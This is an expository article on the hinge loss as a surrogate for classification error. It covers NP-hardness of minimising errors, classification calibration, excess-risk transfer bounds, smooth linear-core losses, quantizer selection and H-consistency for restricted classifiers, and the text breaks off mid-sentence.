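# The hinge loss as a stand-in for classification error in neural networks

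## Classification error, margins and the hinge loss

The hinge loss is a function that engineers minimise to train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. For two categories, labelled +1 and -1, it equals max(0, 1 - y f(x)), where x is the input, y is its correct label and f(x) is the number the classifier outputs. The hinge loss is best known for its use in the support vector machine, a method from the 1990s, but it also works with neural networks, which compute f(x) through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear steps.

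People want a classifier that makes few mistakes on new data, but the number of mistakes is hard to minimise directly, so they minimise the hinge loss instead. Establishing whether a network with a low hinge loss also makes few mistakes takes both theorems and experiments.

### Scores, errors and the best possible classifier

A two-class network turns each input x into a real number f(x), its score. The sign of the score is the predicted label. Multiplying the score by the correct label y, which is +1 or -1, gives the score margin y f(x), which is positive for a correct prediction and negative for a wrong one. A picture with label +1 and score 2.5 has a score margin of 2.5. A picture with label -1 and the same score has a score margin of -2.5, so the prediction is wrong by a wide gap.

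The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. A score of exactly zero favours neither label. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) counts it as a mistake whichever label is correct, so the 0-1 loss at score margin 0 is 1. Averaging the 0-1 loss over the training examples gives the training error, and averaging it over examples kept out of training gives the test error. The test error estimates what people care about, the expected risk R(f), which is the probability that sign f(X) differs from Y for a new pair (X, Y) drawn from the distribution that produced the data.

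Usually no classifier can bring this risk to zero, because the input does not fully determine the label. Let η(x) be the probability that an input x has label +1. If η(x) = 0.7, predicting +1 at x is wrong 30% of the time and predicting -1 is wrong 70% of the time. The Bayes classifier predicts the more probable label at every input. Its risk, R*, is the average of the smaller of η(X) and 1 - η(X), and is the lowest possible. The excess risk of a classifier f is R(f) - R*. Each input where f and the Bayes classifier disagree contributes |2η(x) - 1| to the excess risk, weighted by how common the input is. In the example, |2η(x) - 1| is 0.4. It is near 0 when the two labels are almost equally likely and near 1 when one label is almost certain.

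### Why the error count is hard to minimise

Gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, can't minimize the training error directly. It computes how the loss responds to a tiny change in each weight, then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. But a tiny change in the weights moves each score only slightly, and unless some score crosses zero, every prediction stays the same and so does the training error. As a function of the weights, the training error is therefore flat, with sudden jumps between the flat regions. Gomez, Wang and Tang (2026), in *Differentiable Zero-One Loss via Hypersimplex Projections*, describe its gradient as zero almost everywhere.

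Searching for the best weights without gradients can be computationally hard even for a halfspace, the simplest interesting classifier, whose score is w·x + b and whose boundary is a hyperplane (a flat sheet through the input space). Fast algorithms can find a halfspace that gets every training example right if one exists. Otherwise, finding the halfspace with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time method for it would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

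The difficulty comes from the number of features. *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (He and Little, 2023) gives an exact method whose running time grows as N^(D+1) for N examples with D features. It takes at most 1.2 seconds on 150 examples with 3 features. For 60,000 images of handwritten digits at 28 × 28 pixels, D is 784 and N^(D+1) exceeds 10^3700.

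Settling for a less accurate halfspace doesn't make the problem easy either, at least in the worst case. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2010) considers data with yes/no features that a monomial (an "and" of some features or their negations) labels almost perfectly. Every monomial is also a halfspace, so an almost perfect halfspace exists, but the paper proves that it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that gets even slightly more than half of the examples right. For example, even when a monomial labels 99% of the examples correctly, finding a halfspace that labels 51% correctly is NP-hard, although always predicting the more common label already achieves 50%. Earlier theorems had established the same hardness for data that some halfspace labels almost perfectly; this one shows that the problem stays hard even when a rule as simple as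 a monomial fits the data. These results concern worst-case data, and real data such as photographs may be much easier, but they rule out a fast method that works on all data, unless P = NP.

Researchers have known for more than three decades that training various neural networks for binary classification is also NP-hard, as *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) recounts. Training can be NP-hard even when the network is a single ReLU neuron, which outputs max(0, z) for a weighted sum z.

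Exact minimisation of the error count has recently become possible for very small networks. *Deep-ICE* (He, Miao and Little, 2025) presents an algorithm for networks with one hidden layer of K ReLU neurons, whose running time grows as N^(DK+1). On a graphics processor, it worked through a problem with about 122 billion configurations in minutes. For larger datasets, He, Miao and Little first shrink the data with a heuristic, so the answer is no longer guaranteed to be exact. They report higher training and prediction accuracy than gradient descent achieved on the same small models. The error count therefore seems a perfectly good target where minimising it is feasible, and the objection to it is the amount of computation required.

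These hardness results assume only that P ≠ NP. This has mattered since October 2026, when OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the stronger assumption that the logic problem 3-SAT takes time exponential in its number of variables. Many sharper lower bounds in computer science relied on that hypothesis and have lost their support, though Lance Fortnow pointed out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that their conclusions may still be true. NP-hardness never depended on the hypothesis, and P versus NP was still open when Fortnow returned to the subject in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026).

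A compromise is to keep the 0-1 loss but smooth out its jumps. Gomez and colleagues convert a batch of n scores into n numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to k, the number of positives they expect in the batch, and then take the squared distance to the true labels. A temperature setting controls the smoothing. They report better generalisation when training uses large batches. But as the temperature approaches zero, the conversion approaches a hard yes/no decision and the gradients disappear again.

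### The hinge loss and its relatives

The common practice is to minimise a surrogate loss, a function of the score margin that is easier to handle than the 0-1 loss, and then to classify by the sign of the resulting score. With m = y f(x), three widely used surrogates are:

- hinge loss: max(0, 1 - m)
- squared hinge loss: max(0, 1 - m)²
- logistic loss: log(1 + exp(-m)), with the natural logarithm

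The logistic loss is the two-class form of cross-entropy, the standard loss for neural classifiers.

| Score margin m | 0-1 loss | Hinge | Squared hinge | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1.313 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.474 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.049 |

The hinge loss is never below the 0-1 loss. When m ≤ 0, the 0-1 loss is 1 and the hinge loss is 1 - m, which is at least 1. When m is positive, the 0-1 loss is 0 and the hinge loss can't be negative. So if the average hinge loss on the training set is 0.08, the training error is at most 8%. The logistic loss as written can fall below the 0-1 loss, since it is only 0.693 at m = 0. Dividing it by log 2 makes it an upper bound too, and Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, rescale it for this reason when they plot the losses together.

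The hinge loss is an upper bound on the classification error, but that alone does not ensure that the error falls when the loss does. Suppose two training examples have score margins of -9 and 0.1. The average hinge loss is 5.45, and one example is misclassified. If training moves the score margins to -1 and -0.1, the average hinge loss drops to 1.55, but both examples are misclassified. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) therefore reads too much into the inequality when it takes it to guarantee that minimising the surrogate decreases the classification error. Connecting the *minimum* of the surrogate with the minimum of the error requires a further property, classification calibration, which the hinge loss has.

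The hinge loss is also convex in the score, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never goes below the graph. It is convex because it is the larger of two straight lines, 0 and 1 - m. If the score is linear in the weights, as it is for a halfspace, the average loss is convex in the weights too, so every local minimum is a global one. Bartlett and colleagues give this as the reason for using convex surrogates.

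The argument fails for a network because the score is not linear in the weights. For example, a network with two hidden ReLU neurons can have the score f(x) = a₁ max(0, w₁x) + a₂ max(0, w₂x). On a single training example with x = 1 and y = +1, the weights a₁ = w₁ = 1 and a₂ = w₂ = 0 give a score of 1 and a hinge loss of 0. Swapping the two neurons' weights also gives a loss of 0. Halfway between these settings, all four weights are 0.5, the score is 0.5, and the hinge loss is 0.5. A convex function can't rise between two of its minima, so the hinge loss is not convex in this network's weights. Ben-David and colleagues observe that essentially only linear predictors with convex losses yield a convex problem.

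The hinge loss gives a network a usable gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient for one example is the slope of the loss at m, times y, times the gradient of the score with respect to the weights. The slope of the 0-1 loss is 0 wherever it exists. The slope of the hinge loss is -1 for every m below 1, so all examples that are wrong, or right by too little, have their score gradients weighted equally in size. Above m = 1 the slope is 0 and the example contributes nothing to the gradient. Once every training example has a score margin above 1, the gradient is exactly zero and the hinge loss alone provides no further training signal. The slope of the logistic loss is never 0, and at m = 3 it is still about -0.047.

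At m = 1 the hinge loss has a corner and no derivative, so software uses some value between -1 and 0 in its place. The squared hinge has no corner, but it grows much faster for bad mistakes. At m = -9, the squared hinge is 100 and the hinge loss is 10.

### From the perceptron to the support vector machine

Learning from score margins goes back to the perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt studied around 1960. No one then knew how to adjust all the weights of a layered network, so Rosenblatt fixed the earlier layers and trained only the output unit. The perceptron rule changes the weights only after a mistake, which amounts to gradient descent on max(0, -m), a hinge with its corner at 0. This loss is zero for every correctly classified example, however small its margin.

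The hinge loss proper first appeared with the support vector machine, in *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995). The paper started from an older method that finds, among all hyperplanes separating two classes, the one with the widest empty strip around it, but that fails when no hyperplane separates them. To allow for errors, Cortes and Vapnik gave each training example a slack ξᵢ ≥ 0 and required only that yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 - ξᵢ. They then considered minimising the sum of ξᵢ^σ. For σ close to zero, each positive slack counts as about 1, so the sum counts the examples that miss the required margin. They noted that minimising the number of training errors is "in general NP-complete", and chose σ = 1 to avoid this.

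With σ = 1, the smallest slack that meets the constraints is max(0, 1 - yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)), which is the hinge loss. The simplest soft-margin machine minimises ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ, where the constant C sets how heavily errors count against the width of the strip. Summing the squares of the slacks gives the squared hinge, which the paper's appendix also covers. The paper's experiments instead used the square of the *total* slack, which matches neither loss. On a set of postal digits, machines with polynomial features of degree 2 to 7 had error rates of 4.2% to 4.7%, compared with 5.1% for a five-layer neural network designed for the task.

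In 2006, Bartlett and colleagues wrote that convex methods had "largely displaced earlier nonconvex methods, such as neural networks". Neural networks have since displaced convex methods in turn, and the hinge loss is now used with them too, since its formula does not require f(x) to be linear. Gomez and colleagues include it among the standard losses they compare with their own on image classification.

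### Three meanings of "margin" and two of "calibration"

The strip in the support vector machine is measured by distance in the input space, unlike the score margin. For a halfspace, the distance from x to the boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, which is the size of the score margin divided by the length of w. Suppose f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ - 5 and the input (3, 4) has label +1. The score margin is 20, the length of w is 5, and the distance to the boundary is 4. Doubling w and b doubles the score margin to 40 but doesn't move the boundary, so the distance is still 4. Cortes and Vapnik measure the full width of the strip, 2/‖w‖, while Ben-David and colleagues measure half of it, 1/‖w‖.

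A deep network has no such formula for distance, but its score margins also depend on the scale of the weights. Multiplying the last layer's weights and bias by ten multiplies every score margin by ten without changing any prediction. Theorems about test error therefore use normalised margins, which are score margins divided by some measure of the size of the weights.

Some theorems also assume a boundary margin condition, which requires that few inputs lie close to the true decision boundary, where η(x) passes from one side of 1/2 to the other. This is a property of the data, not the network, so training cannot change whether it holds. A related assumption, which Bartlett and colleagues credit to Mammen and Tsybakov, is that η(X) is rarely near 1/2, and the noise exponent measures how rarely. Many authors also call this a margin condition, but it can hold when the boundary condition fails.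 For example, if η jumps from 0.01 to 0.99 across the boundary, η(X) is never near 1/2, even if many inputs lie close to the boundary.

"Calibration" also has two meanings. A loss is classification-calibrated if driving the excess surrogate risk to zero also drives the excess classification error to zero. Probability calibration instead describes a model whose stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that of all the inputs to which it gives an 80% chance of label +1, about 80% have that label. The hinge loss is classification-calibrated, but a network trained on it outputs scores that are not probabilities, so a score of 0.8 is not an estimate of how often the label is +1.

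## What minimising the expected hinge loss guarantees

The proof that the hinge loss is classification-calibrated is short, but it relies on two idealisations. The first is unlimited data, so we minimise the expected loss over the whole distribution rather than the average over a training sample. The second is that f may be any function of the input, so the score at one input does not constrain the score at another. A real network trained on a finite sample satisfies neither, and each departure adds error. Under both idealisations, we can find the best f by finding the best score at each input separately.

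### The best score at a single input

Fix an input x, and write η for η(x) and f for f(x). With probability η the label is +1 and the hinge loss is max(0, 1 - f). With probability 1 - η the label is -1 and the loss is max(0, 1 + f). For scores between -1 and 1 both expressions are just the straight-line parts, so the expected hinge loss is

η(1 - f) + (1 - η)(1 + f) = 1 + (1 - 2η)f.

If η = 0.7, this is 1 - 0.4f, which is lowest at f = 1, where it equals 0.6. If η = 0.3, it is 1 + 0.4f, which is lowest at f = -1. Going outside the interval doesn't help. Above 1, the label +1 already costs nothing, and the remaining term (1 - η)(1 + f) only grows with f. The same happens in mirror image below -1. So the best score is +1 when η is above 1/2 and -1 when η is below 1/2, which is exactly the output of the Bayes classifier. (At η = 1/2 every score from -1 to 1 is equally good, and at η = 1 so is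 every score from 1 upwards.)

Wahba (2016), in *Statistics 860. Lecture 14*, describes a theorem that Yi Lin published in 2002. Under this theorem, a well-tuned support vector machine estimates the sign of the log-odds ratio, log(η/(1 - η)), and so minimises the expected misclassification rate.

The score f that minimises the expected logistic loss is the log-odds. The expected loss is η log(1 + exp(-f)) + (1 - η) log(1 + exp(f)), and setting its derivative to zero gives 1/(1 + exp(-f)) = η, so f = log(η/(1 - η)). For the squared hinge loss, the score that minimises the expected loss is 2η - 1.

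| η | Best hinge score | Best squared hinge score | Best logistic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | -1 | -0.40 | -0.847 |
| 0.51 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.040 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.847 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.98 | 4.595 |

Every score in the table has the correct sign, so minimising any of these losses exactly gives the Bayes classifier. In practice the minimisation is always approximate, and the losses differ in what happens then.

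### A test for calibration

Bartlett and colleagues define calibration by comparing H(η), the lowest expected loss over all scores, with H⁻(η), the lowest expected loss over scores that are zero or have the opposite sign to the Bayes classifier. A loss is classification-calibrated if H⁻(η) is strictly greater than H(η) for every η other than 1/2. For the hinge loss at η = 0.7, H is 0.6 and H⁻ is 1, which the score 0 attains. If H and H⁻ were equal at some η other than 1/2, the expected loss could approach its lowest value without the score ever taking the correct sign.

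A convex loss φ is calibrated if and only if it is differentiable at 0 and its slope there, φ'(0), is negative. This is because the expected loss has slope (2η - 1)φ'(0) at the score 0. If η is above 1/2, this slope is negative, so a small step towards positive scores lowers the expected loss. The expected loss is also convex, so no negative score has a lower expected loss than 0. Some positive score therefore has a lower expected loss than 0 and every negative score.

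The hinge loss meets the condition because its slope at m = 0 is -1. Its corner at m = 1 does not affect this. The perceptron's loss from the previous section, max(0, -m), has the same shape but with the corner at 0. It fails because a score of 0 at every input gives the lowest possible loss, zero, whatever the labels are.

Bartlett and colleagues also construct a less obvious failure. Let φ(m) be exp(-2m) for m ≤ 0 and exp(-m) for m > 0. This loss is strictly convex, always decreasing and an upper bound on the 0-1 loss. But its slope jumps from -2 to -1 at m = 0, so the best score is exactly 0 at every input where η lies between 1/3 and 2/3. An upper bound on the 0-1 loss can therefore be useless for classification even when minimised exactly. However, any calibrated loss does become an upper bound when multiplied by a large enough constant.

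### From excess hinge risk to excess error

*Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization* (Zhang, 2004) shows that the excess error is at most the excess hinge risk. So when the expected hinge loss is close to its minimum, the classification error is at least as close to its own minimum.

At an input where f has the wrong sign, the expected hinge loss is at least 1, because the best score on the wrong side is 0, which has an expected loss of 1. The lowest attainable value is 2 min(η, 1 - η), which equals 1 - |2η - 1|, so the excess hinge loss at this input is at least |2η - 1|. A wrong prediction there adds exactly |2η - 1| to the excess error. At inputs where f has the right sign, the excess error is zero and the excess hinge loss can't be negative. Averaging over all inputs proves the inequality.

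So if a network's expected hinge loss is within 0.03 of the lowest possible, its error rate is within 3 percentage points of the Bayes risk R*, whatever the distribution. The derivation also shows that the lowest expected hinge loss is exactly 2R*. Substituting this turns Zhang's inequality into

R(f) ≤ (expected hinge loss of f) - R*,

which improves on the plain upper bound from the previous section. With an expected hinge loss of 0.08 and a Bayes risk of 0.03, the error rate is at most 5%, where the plain bound allows 8%.

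Nobody knows R* for real data, though, so we can't measure the excess hinge risk of a particular network. The inequality describes what happens as the hinge risk approaches its minimum, but it can't be used to certify a given model. The error can still rise during training while the hinge loss falls, but the largest possible rise shrinks to zero as the excess hinge risk does.

Bartlett and colleagues extend the argument to every nonnegative loss of the score margin. Take an input where a wrong prediction adds θ to the error, so that η = (1 + θ)/2. Being on the wrong side there costs at least H⁻(η) - H(η) in expected surrogate loss. The ψ-transform of the loss, written ψ(θ), is the largest convex function of θ that never exceeds this cost. Their theorem is that, for every distribution and every f,

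ψ(R(f) - R*) ≤ excess surrogate risk of f.

No larger function would work in place of ψ, because for any θ between 0 and 1 there is a distribution and a classifier with excess error exactly θ and excess surrogate risk as close to ψ(θ) as one likes. The theorem also implies that the pointwise definition of calibration is equivalent to requiring the previous section's definition to hold for every distribution.

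For a convex calibrated loss, ψ(θ) is simply φ(0) - H((1 + θ)/2), the expected loss at score 0 minus the lowest expected loss. The hinge loss gives 1 - (1 - θ) = θ. For the logistic loss, H is the entropy -η log η - (1 - η) log(1 - η), and the formula gives

ψ(θ) = ½[(1 + θ) log(1 + θ) + (1 - θ) log(1 - θ)],

which is never below θ²/2 and very close to it when θ is small.

| Loss | ψ(θ) for θ ≥ 0 | Largest excess error if the excess risk is ε |
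|---|---|---|
| Hinge | θ | ε |
| Squared hinge | θ² | √ε |
| Logistic | about θ²/2 | about √(2ε) |

An excess hinge risk of 0.03 guarantees an error rate within 3 percentage points of the Bayes risk. For the same guarantee, the expected logistic loss must be within about 0.00045 of its minimum.

### An almost even choice

Suppose that η = 0.51 at every input and that a network outputs a score just below zero everywhere. It always predicts -1 and is wrong 51% of the time, while the Bayes classifier is wrong 49% of the time, so the excess error is 0.02. The expected hinge loss is about 1 and the lowest possible is 0.98, so the excess hinge risk is also about 0.02. The expected logistic loss is about log 2, or 0.69315, and the lowest possible is 0.69295, so the excess logistic risk is only 0.0002. A training run with a logistic loss this close to the minimum would look finished, even though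 the network predicts the less likely label at every input.

The gap between the losses is much smaller when the labels are clearer. If η = 0.9 and the score is again just below zero, the excess error and the excess hinge risk are both 0.8, and the excess logistic risk is 0.37. Zhang uses this to sharpen the bound for the logistic loss and remove the square root. If η never comes within δ of 1/2, the excess error is at most the excess logistic risk divided by δ. For example, if η is always below 0.1 or above 0.9, δ is 0.4 and the excess error is at most 2.5 times the excess logistic risk. Zhang notes that η is close to 0 or 1 in many practical applications, and for those the hinge loss has little advantage over the logistic loss in this respect.

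Bartlett and colleagues cover the cases in between with the noise exponent s. Suppose that the share of inputs where η is within t of 1/2 (but not equal to it) is at most a constant times t^s. For the logistic loss, their theorem then bounds the excess error by a constant times ε^((1+s)/(2+s)), where ε is the excess logistic risk. The power is 1/2 when s = 0, which allows any amount of ambiguity, and 2/3 when s = 1. It approaches 1 as s grows. For the hinge loss the power is 1 throughout. (Bartlett and colleagues themselves use the name "noise exponent" for s/(1 + s).)

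### Linear and square-root transfer

The contrast between θ and θ² is general. *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Polyhedral Losses* (Frongillo and Waggoner, 2021) studies polyhedral losses, which, like the hinge loss, are convex and made of finitely many flat pieces. The target can be any error measure with finitely many possible predictions and labels. Frongillo and Waggoner prove that whenever driving a polyhedral loss to its minimum also drives the target error to its minimum, the excess error is at most a constant times the excess surrogate risk.

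The proof works because a polyhedral loss needs only finitely many best scores. The hinge loss needs two, -1 for all η up to 1/2 and +1 for all η from 1/2 upwards. Within each of these ranges, the excess hinge loss and excess error of a fixed score both change linearly with η, so we only need to compare the two at the ends of the ranges, where η is 0, 1/2 or 1. At η = 1/2, no prediction has excess error. At η = 0 or 1, a score on the wrong side has an excess error of 1 and an excess hinge loss of at least 1. The constant for the hinge loss is therefore 1, as in Zhang's inequality. In the general proof, the constant is the largest one needed at any of the ranges' finitely many corners.

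Frongillo and Waggoner also prove a partial converse. If a loss is smooth, and its expected value is strongly convex (curved at least as much as some parabola) near a score on the boundary between two predictions, then no bound on the excess error can be better than a constant times the square root of the excess surrogate risk. Their proof holds the score at the boundary, which is 0 in the two-class case, and lets η approach 1/2. The excess error then shrinks in proportion to 2η - 1, while the excess surrogate risk shrinks in proportion to (2η - 1)², because a smooth, curved function looks like a parabola near its minimum. For any fixed η the logistic loss has linear transfer, but when η is slightly above 1/2 the constant is roughly 2/(2η - 1), which is 100 at η = 0.51 and grows without limit as η approaches 1/2.

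The hinge loss may still not give lower error in the end, because its surrogate risk may fall more slowly. With n training examples, Frongillo and Waggoner expect the excess risk of a polyhedral loss such as the hinge to fall like 1/√n, while 1/n is typical for smooth losses such as the logistic. Ignoring constants, 10,000 examples would give an excess hinge risk of 0.01 and an excess logistic risk of 0.0001. The logistic guarantee depends on the square root of the excess risk, which is also 0.01, so the two guarantees are equal. Mahdavi and colleagues had found the same trade-off within a family of smoothed hinge losses, where more smoothing made the surrogate risk fall faster but the transfer to classification error worse. Frongillo and Waggoner point out that an earlier argument for strictly better rates with the hinge loss than with the logistic loss assumed that both surrogate risks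 fall equally fast.

### Smooth losses with linear transfer

Giving up convexity is one way to get both smoothness and linear transfer. The sigmoid loss 1 - tanh(km), for a constant k > 0, is smooth, and Bartlett and colleagues show that its ψ-transform is |θ|, the same as for the hinge loss. A network's training problem is not convex anyway, but the sigmoid loss still has a drawback. It is nearly flat for badly misclassified examples, so they contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

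Until recently, researchers generally believed that a loss could not be convex, smooth and linear in its transfer all at once. Cao, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses*, constructed such a loss for every target with finitely many predictions. They start from Fenchel-Young losses, a family in which one chooses the lowest expected loss H first and derives the loss function from it. Choosing the entropy for H gives cross-entropy. Cao and colleagues add the lowest achievable target error to H, which for two classes means

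H(η) = entropy of η + min(η, 1 - η).

The extra term puts a kink in H at η = 1/2. The formula for ψ then gives the logistic loss's ψ plus θ/2, so the new loss's excess risk is always at least half the excess error. Adding a term to H corresponds to an operation on the loss called infimal convolution, which preserves the smoothness that comes from the entropy. The resulting losses are called convolutional Fenchel-Young losses.

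In general these losses have no explicit formula, and turning scores into predictions takes a specially built rule. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, give explicit formulas that work with the usual rule of predicting the label with the highest score. Their two-class loss is a straight line near the decision boundary with a smooth curve attached at each end. The logistic version is

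- 1 - m + 2 log 2, for m from -1 to 1
- 2 log(1 + exp(1 - m)), for m above 1
- 2 + 2 log(1 + exp(-1 - m)), for m below -1

The pieces meet with equal slopes, so the loss has no corners. Mohri and Zhong prove that the excess error is at most the excess risk of this loss, just as for the hinge loss. In the example with η = 0.51 and a score just below zero, the excess risk is 0.0204, compared with 0.0002 for the ordinary logistic loss. For two classes, the loss of Cao and colleagues is a special case of the linear-core family, as Mohri and Zhong acknowledge.

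This doesn't contradict the square-root theorem, which requires curvature at the boundary score, because a linear-core loss has none there. Bartlett and colleagues had already observed in 2006 that less curvature around 0 gives a better ψ. Rounding off the hinge's corner at m = 1 doesn't bring the square root back, as long as the line through 0 stays intact. The squared hinge loss does bring it back, because it replaces the straight part around m = 0 with a piece of a parabola.

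Mohri and Zhong check the rates by exact calculation on a biased coin, with η between 0.5001 and 0.6. On a log-log plot of excess error against excess risk, the slope is 1 for the linear-core loss and 1/2 for the logistic loss. They then vary τ, the half-width of the straight part. The theoretical bound on the excess error is the excess risk divided by τ. The slope stays at 1 for τ from 0.1 to 5, but at τ = 0.00001 the curve coincides with the logistic one.

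The coin example involves no training, so it confirms the algebra but gives little evidence about networks. They also trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after corrupting some of the labels, and report a 2.6% improvement over cross-entropy. They attribute that gain to robustness against label noise, which is a different property from the transfer rate. The promised gain in optimisation speed also comes from convex theory, where the optimisation error can fall like 1/T after T steps for smooth convex losses, compared with 1/√T for losses with corners. This comparison doesn't automatically apply to deep networks.

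### When the representation is chosen too

The hinge loss has another connection to the 0-1 loss that the logistic loss lacks. Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (2009), in *On Surrogate Loss Functions and f-Divergences*, consider a classifier that receives only a compressed version z of the input x. For example, sensors in different places may be able to send only a few bits each to a central computer. The designer has to choose both the compression rule, called a quantizer, and the classifier.

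For a given quantizer, let μ(z) be the probability that the label is +1 and the output is z, and π(z) the probability that the label is -1 and the output is z. Let V be the sum of |μ(z) - π(z)| over all z, which measures how well the quantizer separates the two classes. The lowest achievable error is (1 - V)/2, and the lowest expected hinge loss is 1 - V. The hinge loss minimum is exactly twice the error minimum, so a quantizer that minimises one also minimises the other. The lowest logistic loss depends on a different measure of separation, the capacitory discrimination, and may rank quantizers differently.

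Suppose both labels are equally common and only one of two sensors can transmit. Sensor A reports the correct label 80% of the time. Sensor B reports the correct label half the time and otherwise sends a blank.

| Sensor | Lowest error | Lowest hinge loss | Lowest logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.347 |

Someone choosing by hinge loss picks sensor A, which is better for classification, while someone choosing by logistic loss picks B, because certainty on half the inputs lowers the logistic loss more than it lowers the error. More data would not correct the choice of B.

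Nguyen and colleagues prove that Zhang's inequality still holds for the hinge loss, with the same constant, when the quantizer and the classifier are chosen together. They also prove that a loss ranks quantizers in the same order as the error on every distribution only if its measure of separation is essentially V. The logistic and exponential losses don't meet this condition, even though both are classification-calibrated. The result may also be relevant to neural networks, because their early layers produce a representation for the last layer to classify. But the theorem assumes a discrete code and a classifier that can be any function of it. Also, if the representation loses nothing relevant, the two losses again lead to the same classifier.

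### What the ideal score leaves out

The score that minimises the expected hinge loss is 1 whether η is 0.51 or 0.99, so it shows only which side of 1/2 η lies on. Zhu and Hastie make the same comparison between the support vector machine, which estimates only the sign of η - 1/2, and kernel logistic regression, which uses the logistic loss instead. The logistic regression score f gives the probability as exp(f)/(1 + exp(f)).

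When the classes overlap, hinge-loss scores cluster around 1 and -1 and don't indicate how confident a prediction is, which Zhang considers a significant disadvantage. A doctor deciding whether to order another test would want to know if the chance of disease is 51% or 99%. Zhang prefers the squared hinge loss, despite its square-root transfer, because η can be recovered from its ideal score f as (f + 1)/2. The smooth losses with linear transfer also keep this information. With the logistic linear-core loss, the ideal score for η above 1/2 is 1 + log(η/(1 - η)), which is 1.04 at η = 0.51 and 5.60 at η = 0.99.

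The logistic loss also has a weakness at the extremes, where it needs very large scores. The score must be 6.9 at η = 0.999, and no finite score is enough at η = 1. Zhang gives the example of a coin that lands heads 99.9% of the time and two candidate models, one with a 100% chance of heads and one with a 10% chance. The 100% model is far better for predicting the next toss, but it gives tails probability zero, so its logistic loss becomes infinite the first time tails appears. Minimising the logistic loss therefore selects the 10% model.

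Users of the hinge loss who need probabilities usually add a separate step after training. In Platt scaling, which John Platt devised for support vector machines, they leave the trained classifier as it is, collect its scores on examples kept out of training, and fit the curve

P(label is +1) = 1/(1 + exp(Af + B))

to the labels of those examples. Only the two numbers A and B are adjustable, and maximum likelihood, which here means minimising the logistic loss, determines them. Platt also suggested replacing the target probabilities 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme values, to avoid overfitting. With 98 positive examples, the target for a positive example would be 99/100.

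Platt scaling can only use information that the scores contain. Suppose a network reached the ideal hinge solution on data where half of the inputs with score 1 have η = 0.51 and the other half have η = 0.99. Any function of the score must assign all these inputs the same probability, and the best choice is the average, 0.75. Platt scaling is useful in practice because trained classifiers stop short of the ideal solution, and their scores still tend to be larger where the label is more certain.

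## Limits of the guarantee for restricted networks and many classes

Zhang's inequality holds for every neural network, but it defines excess hinge risk relative to the lowest hinge risk that any function of the input can reach. A network of a given size with bounded weights may not get near that value. Among such networks, the one with the lowest hinge risk can make far more mistakes than another.

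A separate problem arises with more than two classes, even if the scores can be any function of the input. Two well-known multiclass versions of the hinge loss can reach their minimum without scoring the most probable class above all the others.

### How the hinge loss can pick a bad classifier

Ben-David and colleagues construct a small example with a single real-valued input and a linear score, f(x) = wx + b. With numbers filled in, the data look like this:

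| Input x | Label | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| -1 | +1 | 5% |
| -0.05 | -1 | 45% |
| 0.05 | +1 | 45% |
| 1 | -1 | 5% |

The best linear classifier predicts the sign of x and is wrong only on the outer points, which make up 10% of the data. By symmetry, the hinge loss is lowest at b = 0. For w between -1 and 20, the expected hinge loss is

0.1(1 + w) + 0.9(1 - 0.05w) = 1 + 0.055w.

The hinge loss is smallest at w = -1, where it equals 0.945. The resulting score, f(x) = -x, has the wrong sign at both inner points, so it is wrong 90% of the time.

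The inner points are so close to zero that a moderate slope hardly affects their loss, but it greatly affects the loss of the outer points. A slope of w = 20 would give the inner points a score margin of 1 and the outer points a score margin of -20, and the expected loss would be 2.1.

Other convex losses have the same weakness. Ben-David and colleagues prove that for any convex loss and any positive error rate, there are data on which the best linear classifier has that error rate but the minimiser of the loss is wrong almost all the time.

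This is consistent with calibration. The input determines the label here, so the Bayes risk is 0, and an unrestricted score could reach a hinge loss of 0. A linear score can't, because the Bayes classifier changes sign three times along the line and a linear score can change sign only once. A network with a few hidden ReLU neurons could fit all four points.

### H-consistency bounds

For a restricted class H, it makes more sense to compare a network with the best member of H. Let R*(H) be the lowest classification error in H. A loss is H-consistent if driving its risk down to the lowest value in H also drives the classification error down to R*(H). The four-point example shows that the hinge loss is not H-consistent for linear scores, since the linear score that minimises the hinge risk has an error of 0.90, while R*(H) is 0.10.

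In *H-Consistency Bounds for Surrogate Loss Minimizers*, Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2022) prove inequalities that hold for a restricted class H, but these need an extra term called the minimisability gap. For a given loss, the gap is the lowest expected loss that a single member of H can reach, minus the lowest expected loss when we may pick a different member of H at each input.

In the four-point example, the first number for the hinge loss is 0.945. The second is 0, because for any single input, some line gives a score margin above 1. The hinge gap is therefore 0.945, and the same calculation gives a gap of 0.10 for the 0-1 loss.

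Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, gives the general theorem. For the hinge loss, if the class can produce every score from -1 to 1 at every input, it becomes

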